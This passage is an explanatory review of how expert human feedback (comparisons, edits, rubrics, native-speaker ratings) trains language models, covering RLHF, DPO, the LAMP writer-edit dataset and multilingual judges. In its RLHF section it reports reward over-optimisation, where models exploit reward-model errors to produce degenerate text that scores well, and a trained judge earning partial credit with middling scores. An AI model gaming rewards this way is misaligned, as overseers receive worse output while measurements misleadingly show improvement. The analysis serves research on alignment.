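# Expert human feedback in training language models: what it changes, how fast models learn it, and whether it stays necessary

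## How human judgements are used to train a language model

Expert human feedback consists of corrections, comparisons or explanations that people with recognised skill give on a language model's output and that developers use to train the model. These experts include novelists, physicians, programmers and native speakers of many languages, often working as contractors. They write sample answers, choose between drafts, mark faults and fill in grading checklists.

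People disagree about how long developers will need experts, partly because the question combines several others. A correction can lose its value once a model has learned it, while the person who made it keeps finding new faults. Experts as a group could become less useful on one task but stay necessary on another. People might also want to keep some decisions for themselves, even where a model could predict their choices. Much of this depends on what happens to a judgement after someone makes it.

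A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of human writing and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at guessing the next word or piece of a word. A model that predicts text well can still give bad answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. Developers want a model to recognise the misconception, but they don't want it to state the misconception as true half the time someone asks about it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people judge good.

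Some tasks don't need a human judge, because a program can check a sum or run code against tests. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call tasks that lack such a check "fuzzy", including creative writing and diplomacy. Idiomatic translation is fairly fuzzy, and it makes a convenient small example.

### One bad sentence, six kinds of feedback

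French speakers describe a downpour with *il pleut des cordes*, literally "it's raining ropes". The Connexion's *Rain, calm, rain*, a weather column for English-speaking readers, gives "it's raining stair rods" as the nearest English phrase. Lawless French's *Idiomatic French Expression* marks the idiom as informal and translates *Je ne veux pas sortir – il pleut des cordes !* as "I don't want to go out – it's pouring!" *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) uses an example in the other direction, from English into French, and contrasts *il pleut des cordes* with a literal French translation of "cats and dogs".

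Suppose a model translates the Lawless French sentence as "I don't want to go out, it rains ropes." Each word is a dictionary translation of the French, but no English speaker would say the sentence. An expert could respond in six ways.

| Form of feedback | What the expert supplies | What training can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answer | "I'm staying in. It's pouring." | A good output to imitate, with no indication of what was wrong with the old one |
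| Preference comparison | Picks "it's raining hard" over "it rains ropes" | Which of two outputs is better |
| Score | 3 out of 7 | Roughly how good the output is, but not where it fails |
| Edit | Replaces "it rains ropes" with "it's pouring" and leaves the rest | The place of the fault and one repair |
| Written comment | "This is an idiom for heavy rain. Translate the meaning, and keep it informal." | The reason, which may carry over to other idioms |
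| Rubric criterion | "Renders idioms by their meaning": not met | Whether the output has one named property |

The comparison is the least informative of these judgements. It is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less when the answer is predictable. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists what a comparison leaves out, including the strength of the preference and the reasons for it. A training program can't tell from one choice whether the annotator objected to the content or the punctuation. A rubric criterion also gets a yes or a no, but someone has already written the reason into the criterion.

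Developers have extended the numerical formats to record more than a single score or choice. A ranking of nine answers can carry about 18 bits of information, because nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, while a seven-point score carries at most 2.8 bits. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, annotators scored each answer separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to grade their comparisons from "slightly better" to "much better" and to add a sentence or two of justification.

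Scores and comparisons do not show where a long answer goes wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3* that a low accuracy score is little help when the answer runs to thousands of words, so annotators for their dataset wrote comments of two to ten sentences. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that annotators need about three times as long to write a comment as to make a comparison, which is reasonable given how much more a comment contains.

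The harder problem is using a written comment to update a model's parameters. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people write imprecisely, and differently across cultures, which makes it difficult to fit a scoring model to their comments. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used comments indirectly. They gave a language model its own draft and a comment on it, had it produce several revisions, picked the revision that best incorporated the comment, and fine-tuned on that revision. This method needs a capable model. When the feedback was about removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

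An edit avoids some of this, because the difference between the two versions shows where the fault is without any need to interpret prose. A developer can also treat the edit as a comparison that the edited version wins, though this discards the information about where the fault was. But in early rounds of the HelpSteer3 work, many editors ignored the comments they were given and changed whatever they personally disliked. Those edits made the text shorter on average, which the team suggest is probably because deleting is easier than writing. Models trained on the good edits often returned the original unchanged. Most of an edited text matches its original, so copying the original gives a nearly correct output.

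### From comparisons to a trained model

Comparisons still became the standard format. They are quick to collect, and as Rafailov and colleagues note, people often find it easier to judge between two answers than to write an expert one. The procedure that uses them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT.

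OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate sample answers written by annotators, using about 13,000 prompts. This made the model's answers good enough to be worth comparing. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, though many of these follow from the others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

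Next, the developers fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. They made it from a language model by replacing the last layer. To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

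Here $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, and the sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If "it's pouring" scores 2 and "it rains ropes" scores 1, the predicted chance that an annotator picks the first is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of four gives 0.98. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices more probable, by reducing the loss $-\log P$ for each choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked "it's pouring" and 1.31 if the annotator picked "it rains ropes", so the less expected choice produces the larger adjustment.

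By the same arithmetic, a judgement carries less information the better the reward model already predicts it. When the model correctly predicts a choice with probability 0.73, one more judgement carries about 0.84 bits on average. At 0.98, it carries about 0.13. The hundredth annotator to reject the ropes therefore adds almost nothing, while a comparison involving an idiom missing from the training data may still add close to a full bit.

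InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, close to the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with one another. But the reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) systematically favoured longer summaries. When annotators made small improvements to summaries, the reward model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, against 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. When the improvement made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for the humans.

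In the last step of RLHF the language model answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read them. This is where the method saves labour, since the reward model can go on scoring for as long as the computers run. The quantity that training maximises also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

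$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty lowers its score by about 0.23. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the model from settling on one stock kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score.

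The second purpose matters because reinforcement learning is good at finding a reward model's errors. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising during training while quality, as the expert sees it, falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced this deliberately by training a series of summarisers with increasing pressure against one reward model. Light pressure improved the summaries, but under heavy pressure the scores became negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. For a post by a man of 28 who wanted to learn gymnastics, an over-optimised model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and several of its other summaries ended with "pls halp". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rose and then fell. They used a large reward model in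 place of human annotators, because checking quality constantly with people would have cost too much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did barely better than chance. More data raised the true score and reduced the decline. In their runs, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model.

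Adding more comparisons improves a model only slowly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper limit on improvement. The limit grows with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the model may move from its starting point, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. The paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, closely fit this pattern. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without using anything learned from earlier judgements. It doesn't cover an expert who looks at the current model's newest mistakes and comments on those. Such an expert may well improve the model more per hour of work.

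Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets from comparisons to a trained model without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about the penalised objective above: its best solution is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Turned round, this means that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels:

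$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right)$$

Everything on the right now comes from the language model itself, so training can directly raise this probability for the choices that annotators made. Say $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has so far doubled the probability of "it's pouring" and halved that of "it rains ropes". The formula gives a probability of only 0.53 that annotators prefer "it's pouring", so training pushes the two further apart. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better, with a much simpler training procedure. It still needs annotators, because it learns from the same comparisons. It is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues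 fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods.

### Who the annotators are

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces RLHF to work on games and robotics in 2017. InstructGPT applied it to a general assistant in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. After training on their work, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that annotators preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These contractors were generalists. OpenAI screened them for how well they recognised and handled sensitive content and whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, but not for knowledge of any subject. Generalists suited prompts such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. As models took on harder work, developers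 sought people who could judge whether it was correct, and Nvidia's datasets reflect this change. About 200 annotators in the United States produced HelpSteer in 2023. Two years later, HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and 54% of its samples came from specialist pools for science, code or languages other than English. Reward models trained on it beat earlier ones by roughly ten percentage points on two benchmarks. But the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and had much longer conversations, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the specialists.

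The recruiters for HelpSteer3-Preference asked for different things in different pools: a relevant degree for science, work experience for software, fluency for languages. Behind these requirements lie three ideas of what an expert is, and they come apart in practice. A credential is easy to check and tells a developer that some institution once vouched for a person's knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the person can explain what is wrong with a paragraph. Skill at the task shows in the work itself, and a novelist may have plenty of it with no degree at all. A developer who wants skill has to set a trial, as OpenAI did when it had candidates answer delicate prompts and marked the answers out of seven. (Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, none had a doctorate.)

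Membership of a language community is a separate qualification from education. A French speaker who left school at sixteen knows what *il pleut des cordes* means and when it would sound odd, whereas a professor who learned French as an adult might have to look it up. Fluency is only a rough stand-in for membership, because a fluent learner can still miss what sounds odd. Native speakers' judgement also differs from that of other experts. What French speakers generally say is correct French, whereas physicians can all agree on a dose and be wrong. Whether membership also gives annotators a right to decide how a model should speak is a separate question, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats as a matter of authority.

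## Professional writers editing machine-written prose

Good writers disagree about prose, so literary writing is a demanding test of what expert feedback can add. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid professional writers to correct paragraphs written by language models and logged every change. They called the resulting dataset LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

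The team, at the software company Salesforce, started with about 1,200 published paragraphs. Most were fiction from *The New Yorker*, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction, such as to describe what a woman called Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry. The team discarded the bad instructions and gave each of the remaining 1,057 to GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The three were leading models in 2024 but are now several generations old, so LAMP shows how models wrote then.

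Eighteen writers did the editing. All held a Master of Fine Arts degree or were studying for one, and they included magazine editors, a screenwriter and a high-school teacher. The team paid $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, or $4 a paragraph and roughly 50 cents an edit. Each batch took about three hours. Writers could rewrite or delete any passage and label the fault, with no limit on the number of edits. They scored each paragraph out of ten before and after editing.

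### Seven kinds of fault

The labels came from a pilot round in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The team merged their 50 labels into seven. In the main round, writers chose "Other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits, though picking a label from a menu is also less work than inventing one.

| Fault | The model's words | The writer's change |
|---|---|---|
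| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "the sound of sirens" | "the music of sirens" |
| Poor sentence structure | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | A new sentence: "His words started to slur, blurring one into the next." |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | "cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | Being alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back." |
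| Purple prose | "a residue of weary resilience and a few hopeful echoes" | "She cried without relief." |
| Lack of specificity and detail | "Her irritation slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm" | Adds that the noise meant someone else was awake too |
| Tense inconsistency | Snowflakes "began to drift" down | Snowflakes "drifted" down |

Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. The other three faults shared the remaining 17%. The labels are imprecise. For instance, both versions of the snowflake sentence are in the past tense, so it's hard to see what was inconsistent. About three-quarters of the edits replaced text with something of similar length, 18% were deletions and 8% were insertions.

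The writers did not know which model had written which paragraph, and their marks for quality did not differ significantly between the three models. Some writers marked much more harshly than others (one writer's median mark for unedited text was 7, another's was 2), so the team put the marks on a common scale. On that scale, the models averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 for non-fiction and about 4.5 for fiction. The models' paragraphs also had much the same faults in much the same proportions. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from the same books and from overlapping pools of annotators, but did not test either explanation.

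To measure how much writers agreed, the team had three of them edit the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. About 57% of the text that one writer marked overlapped with text that another had marked. Agreement fell to 23% when the writers also had to give the problem the same label, such as "cliché". All three disliked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", which two called a cliché and the third called unnecessary exposition. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", one rewrote it with the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height", and one cut it.

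*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) describes a similar pattern among five professional copy-editors, who marked faults in news articles and answers to questions. They disagreed mostly about terminology and how to apply the labels, and much less about which passages were bad. Disagreement over labels may not matter much for training. The three repairs to the riddle are a bigger problem, because a model that learns to imitate edits would see three quite different corrections of the same bad phrase.

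### Automatic editing

The team next tried prompting the models to edit their own work, without changing any parameters. The first prompt showed the model example paragraphs with the writers' markings and asked it to find the faults in a new one. With five examples, the best models' choices overlapped with the writers' 46% of the time, compared with 57% between one writer and another. Showing 25 examples didn't help. The model then rewrote each faulty passage, using a second prompt that defined that kind of fault and gave 25 examples of how writers had fixed it. A program put the rewritten passages back into the paragraph.

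Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by a model. The versions were unlabeled and in random order, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had worked on before. Three people ranked each set, for a total of 600 rankings. The writer-edited version came first 65% of the time, with an average rank of 1.5. The model-edited version averaged 1.99. The original averaged 2.51 and came last 60% of the time.

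In half of these sets, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and in the other half it found the faults itself. The average rank was 1.99 in both halves, so the models seem to have been weak at rewriting rather than at finding what to rewrite. They were good at simplifying ornate sentences, and turned "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" into "he remained confused", but they were bad at adding detail. When a model had to be more specific about a man who "seems to embody the city's frustrations", it described his face as "a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect".

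The judges had also worked as editors in this experiment, and all had trained in similar writing programmes. Their rankings are good evidence that such writers prefer each other's edits, but other readers might rank the versions differently.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

A model can easily produce twenty rewrites of a bad paragraph, but they are only useful if something can pick out the best one. Asking a professional writer every time would be slow and expensive, so the obvious candidate is another language model. Members of the same group had already tried this, with more elaborate feedback than edits.

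For Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, eight people who wrote or taught creative writing proposed 126 ways to assess a short story. The team condensed these into 14 yes-or-no tests, grouped under the four headings of the Torrance Tests, a well-known psychological measure of creativity:

- Fluency: pacing, the balance of scene and summary, literary devices, the ending, and coherence.
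- Flexibility: convincing perspectives, a balance of inner life and outward action, and turns that are both surprising and appropriate.
- Originality: a new idea, freedom from cliché, and an original form.
- Elaboration: a believable setting, developed characters, and meaning below the surface.

Ten other experts, including professors and literary agents, applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The gap was especially wide for meaning below the surface, where the magazine's stories passed 88.9% of the time and no model's stories passed more than 11.1% of the time.

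Three experts judged every story. Their agreement on individual tests averaged 0.41 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69), so the rubric is more reliable as an overall score than test by test.

The team then had the same three models apply the tests and compared their answers with the experts' majority verdicts. Average agreement, measured on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa), was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. The highest figure for any single test was 0.31, for GPT-4 on whether a story was free of clichés. The models' verdicts were therefore almost useless as a substitute for the experts'. Later papers have not always conveyed this. *CLIN* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate short Persian literary texts, summarises the result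 as weak agreement on several dimensions. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) correctly describes it as close to zero, and fairly notes that the experts themselves agreed only moderately.

Those models were from 2023, but the difficulty has persisted. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. The rank correlation was above 0.30 for only one quality, elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise.

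### Training a judge on edits

If general models can't judge prose, a model trained on writers' edits might be able to. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model for writing quality on LAMP, which by then had grown to 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs.

The team assumed that the writer had improved each paragraph, and turned a thousand pairs of original and edited paragraphs into 4,000 training examples. In two of the four examples from each pair, the model had to choose the better paragraph. These showed the pair in both orders so that the model couldn't use position to find the answer. In the other two, it had to predict the writer's score for a single paragraph. The best reward model was built from ModernBERT-Large, which was designed to analyse text rather than generate it. It did better than versions built from the much larger Llama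 3.1 70B.

The team reported that the reward model picked the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged across five datasets with 4,729 comparisons in total. OpenAI's o3, the best general language model in the test, scored 64.3%. One dataset, Synthetic Mirror, compares human writing with machine writing and has a large effect on the averages, so the last column below leaves it out.

| Judge | All five datasets | Synthetic Mirror | Average of the other four |
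|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 67.9% |
| Pangram (a detector of machine-written text) | 65.0% | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| Skywork (a general reward model) | 60.5% | 90.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, shown five examples | 54.3% | 39.5% | 58.0% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% | 31.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 49.3% |

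GPT-4o scored only 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, which means it preferred the machine's text more than nine times out of ten. The paper also shows a language model preferring machine-written prose to a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. But Pangram, which only estimates whether a machine wrote something, got everything right. A judge could therefore get a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror by recognising machine prose, without any sense of quality.

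Without that dataset, the reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. The remaining lead comes from LAMP's own held-out paragraphs, where the reward model scored 72.6% and o3 41.4%. On the other three datasets, o3 did as well or better. The edits clearly taught the reward model what LAMP's writers preferred, which general models had not picked up, but it's less clear that they taught it to recognise good writing elsewhere. The reward model scored 51% on votes by ordinary users of a public website, about the same as guessing.

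Nine professional writers then tested whether the scores were useful in practice. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama on the LAMP edits so that each could find and rewrite faults without long prompts. For each of 100 drafts, a fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model scored them. The writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. With 1 as the best rank, the averages were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively. The random edit ranked only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among the edits.

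An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. However, choosing the best of 20 puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning would. The experiment can't show whether the scores would stay reliable under reinforcement learning or whether over-optimisation would set in. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the improved text "no where near expert quality writing".

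### Whether newer models have the same faults

Evidence about current models is thin. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what was available up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. In forum posts, some users still complained about stock phrases while others found the prose clearer, but such posts can't show how common either experience is. *Fabula* (2026), about a writing tool developed with professional writers, describes models' creative writing as improving with each release.

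*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) comes closest to retesting one of LAMP's categories. It compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with a model built for fiction. One of its seven measures is whether a story explains things only when the scene calls for it, which is close to LAMP's unnecessary exposition. All three models did relatively poorly, though the specialised one did much better than the other two. Language models extracted information from each story and fixed rules turned it into a score, without any writers taking part. The team also used the measures to showcase its own model.

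Other studies describe habits that LAMP has no label for. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes how chatbots deny one thing to assert something grander, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." It cites a large comparison in which models' style differed more from human writing after training to follow instructions than before, and the difference persisted in larger models. A LAMP writer would probably have labeled this habit a cliché. Phrases become clichés as readers meet them more often, so the list of clichés that a model should avoid will keep changing.

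The models also differ from each other more than LAMP would suggest. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three current models identified almost perfectly whether a text came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They described OpenAI's GPT models as hedging their claims and relying on aphorisms, and Anthropic's Claude as having a dry wit and ending quietly. A recognisable habit need not be a fault. None of these 2026 studies had professional writers edit new paragraphs with LAMP's categories, so they can't show whether the proportions from 2024 still hold.

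### What editors leave in

An edit shows only what the editor noticed and thought worth changing. The rest of the text is the same in the original and edited versions, so a reward model that compares them learns nothing about it. A language model trained to imitate the edited version will reproduce the untouched sentences along with the improved ones, so it matters how much machine style remains after editing.

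Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this in a preregistered experiment, *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* They recruited 100 fluent English speakers, not professional writers, through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and analysed the work of 81. Participants worked on pieces such as wedding vows and apology letters, for which they cared about sounding like themselves. They wrote some of these alone. For others, they spent at least two minutes editing a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini had produced from their notes. A separate model then compared the style of the texts. Given one sample of a person's unassisted writing, it picked out another by the same person from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

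Editing made the drafts more like the person's own writing and less like a machine's. But the edited drafts were still closer to machine prose than to what the same people wrote alone, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also more like other people's edited drafts than like the editor's unassisted writing. One participant changed about 9% of the words in a set of wedding vows, and an AI detector's score for the text did not change.

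On average, however, the participants rated their edited drafts as just as true to their own style as the pieces they had written from scratch, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may overlook the less well-known signs of machine style, or that the measurement may pick up features people don't consider part of their style. They also note that each person's edited and unassisted pieces were on different topics, which could have exaggerated the gap.

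Professional writers probably catch more. LAMP's writers made about eight edits per 200 words, aiming to improve the prose rather than make it sound like their own. But the writer who made 9.4 edits per paragraph evidently saw problems that colleagues let stand, and Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that fatigue may have made later edits less thorough. Editors may also read smooth text less critically. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers made substantially fewer edits to AI-written scientific abstracts than to human-written ones when they didn't know the source, and felt more confident about the edits they made. The study attributes this mainly to qualities of the text such as readability. A low edit count could therefore mean either that there was little to fix or that the faults were harder to see.

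Some faults are also too large to fix by rewording a 200-word passage. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* complained of characters who vanished after half a paragraph and endings that grew ever grander in scope. A developer can avoid starting from a machine's draft by training on an author's complete works, the method tested in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026).

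## Native speakers judging idiomatic phrasing

Nearly all English speakers can hear that "it rains ropes" is wrong, though few could edit a short story for a magazine. The sentence is grammatical, but grammar allows far more sentences than people ever say. Native speakers know which ones are in use because they have heard the language all their lives. Language models also learn from usage, but much of their training text is English, and English phrasing turns up in their other languages.

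*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents, the spoken chatbots that answer companies' customer calls, in English and five other languages. Native speakers reviewed what the agents said. One Portuguese agent said "nenhum voo ainda foi voado", or "no flight has yet been flown", which is grammatical but copies the English idiom of flying a flight. Spanish agents said "user id" in English, and Korean agents read callers the names of software functions, such as check_sim_status.

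The agents also made mistakes in how they addressed people. Portuguese agents mixed formal and informal address. Hindi agents left off *-ji*, a respectful ending for names, and Korean agents left out the verb marking that shows respect for the person a sentence is about. In Mandarin, reviewers found unsuitable titles and missing particles, the short words at the end of a sentence that set its tone. An agent can make these mistakes even when it translates every English word correctly, because the English has no honorific or particle to translate.

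Hindi verbs also change with the speaker's gender. The agents had female voices, yet in about half of the Hindi calls they used masculine forms for themselves. The researchers had accidentally left the agent's gender out of the instructions. When they added it in a small follow-up of 30 calls per language, gender errors became less common in Portuguese but more common in Hindi.

A language model used as a judge flagged unnatural phrasing in 30% to 43% of utterances, depending on the voice system. To check the judge, native speakers labelled about 60 examples per language. The judge agreed with them almost perfectly in Spanish (Cohen's kappa of 0.97) and less well in Hindi (0.63). Grok, from xAI, had the most unnatural phrasing but completed the most tasks, so a company that measured only task completion would have ranked it first.

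### Collecting ratings in 47 language varieties

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta (2025) went further in *MENLO* and trained models on native speakers' judgements. They covered 47 language varieties, counting Brazilian and European Portuguese separately, and likewise Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters. They recruited annotators from the region where each variety is spoken.

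The project builds on a 1984 theory by the sociolinguist Allan Bell, who argued that people adjust their style to their audience. If he is right, native speakers have no single way to phrase something, and a prompt has to make the audience clear. The team wrote prompts in English with gaps for local details, and native speakers translated the prompts and filled in the gaps. One prompt was a question about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written from scratch in each language would have better reflected how its speakers talk.

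GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5, all now several generations old, supplied two answers to each prompt. At least three annotators scored both answers from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities.

| Quality | What the annotators judged |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the answer is coherent, clear and free of grammatical errors |
| Tone | Whether it is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair |
| Localised tone | Whether it uses local expressions and suits the culture |
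| Localised factuality | Whether it is accurate, complete and grounded in local knowledge |

In a pilot, team members rated answers in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree. They then rewrote the instructions to name specific signs of quality. For example, an answer with no serious errors but without the most suitable polite wording gets a 3 on formality. An answer can get a 1 on local facts for explaining to local readers what they all know. The team also screened annotators with a test and trained one or two experts per language, who gave the other annotators feedback and supplied reference scores. The finished dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers and 81,014 annotations.

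The paper reports that agreement between annotators was similar in every language and reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which would be remarkable for such a subjective task. It also reports that only 80% of pairs of ratings fell within one point of each other. If the other fifth differed by two points or more, alpha should be nearer 0.7, given how spread out the scores are. Annotators evidently agreed fairly well, though perhaps not as well as 0.84 suggests.

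The scores also measure more than whether an answer sounds native. The fluency instructions give credit for bullet points. In one published example, a Danish user asks how to read tiny notes on their wrist during an exam. A polite refusal scored 2 and an answer full of tips scored 4, though both could be perfectly idiomatic Danish. The difference is apparently because the instructions for tone discourage preaching.

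### Training a judge on the ratings

Paying people to rate answers in 47 varieties is expensive, so the team tested whether models could replace them. The team used each annotator's or model's scores to determine which of two answers was better or whether they tied. The models' verdicts matched the annotators' 37% to 45% of the time when the models graded each answer separately, and 50% to 59% of the time when they were given both together. Giving the models the annotators' written instructions helped them grade single answers but made little difference when they could compare two.

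The team then used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, as judges on about 4,400 of the pairs. For each answer, the judge earned one point for matching the annotators' score exactly, or half a point for a score that was off by one. It earned another point for ranking the two answers correctly, and lost points for omitting scores or formatting them badly.

Suppose the annotators scored two answers 4 and 2. A judge that gave them 4 and 3 would earn 2.5 out of 3 points, while one that gave both a 3 would earn only 1. The point for order was important. When the team left it out and kept the half points, Qwen3-4B predicted preferences with 51% accuracy, compared with 58% when only exact scores counted, probably because the judge could earn half points by giving every answer a middling score.

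With the full set of rewards, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 57% to 60% and Llama 4 Scout's from 56% to 63%. The best untrained judge, GPT-4.1, scored 59%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy ranged from 82% in Turkish to 38% in Bengali, and these differences didn't simply follow how much text exists in each language.

A judge the team trained on the English ratings alone did worse than the baseline across the 47 varieties. This is good evidence that native speakers of the other languages contributed something English speakers could not. However, training barely helped with localised factuality. A judge needs information to know what people eat at a particular festival, so Whitehouse and colleagues suggest letting it search.

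### How much the trained model improved

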